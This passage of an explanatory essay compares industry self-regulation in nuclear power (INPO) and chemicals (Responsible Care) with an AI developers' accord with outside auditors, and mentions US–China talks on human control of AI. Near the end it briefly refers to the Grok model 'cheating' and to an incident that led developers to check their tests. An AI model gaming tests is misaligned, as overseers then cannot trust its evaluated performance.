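The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included this. The leaders agreed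 on a danger and a principle, but neither country has accepted a limit on its developers.

### Two older industries

Companies in other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident anywhere could turn the public against all nuclear power, so every operator now had reason to worry about how competent the others were. By the end of the year the US operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

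Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drawing on interviews and the industry's own documents. INPO sends inspectors, including experienced staff on loan from other operators, to grade each plant. At a private annual meeting, it tells the chief executives how their plants compare. An executive with a bad grade has to face colleagues who know that his plant endangers theirs. The insurer that the operators jointly own also requires them to belong to INPO.

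The safety record improved, with emergency reactor shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But Rees's case study had no comparison group of similar plants outside INPO, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Rees emphasizes the government's role, and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the top two executives soon left. Pressure from other operators worked much better once a regulator had shown it would close a plant.

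The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, had no comparable threat behind it. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies wanted to restore public trust. From 1989 their trade association required members to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the program's early years, the association did not require outside inspections or expel members for breaking the codes.

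Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, using reports of toxic emissions filed with the government between 1987 and 1996. Since large factories usually pollute more, they compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Then they compared the progress of members and non-members.

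Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the program's reputation without the work it required. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't prove that membership slowed their improvement. But the study doesn't support the idea that shared codes improve behavior without inspection and penalties, and it is stronger evidence than Rees's case study because it has a comparison group.

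| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI developers under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members compete for customers? | Very little, since most had local monopolies | Yes | Yes, intensely |
| Who inspects? | A shared body that includes rivals' staff | Nobody had to | An auditor that each company hires |
| Who learns the results? | The other chief executives | Mostly the company itself | The company's own board |
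| What happens to a careless member? | Pressure from the others, insurance trouble and possibly closure by a regulator | Very little | Public embarrassment |

AI resembles the chemical industry more than the nuclear industry. The accord provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but the auditors report to the company that hired them and nobody has to act on what they find. Developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, though. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident drew political attention to the whole industry and prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

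Hassabis's standards body could bring AI closer to the nuclear model if every frontier developer had to join, members could see one another's results, and a regulator could block a release. Competition would still be an obstacle. A nuclear operator in Ohio could lend its best engineers to a plant in Georgia without losing customers, but if OpenAI lent its best alignment researchers to SpaceXAI to reduce Grok's cheating, it would be improving a competing product.
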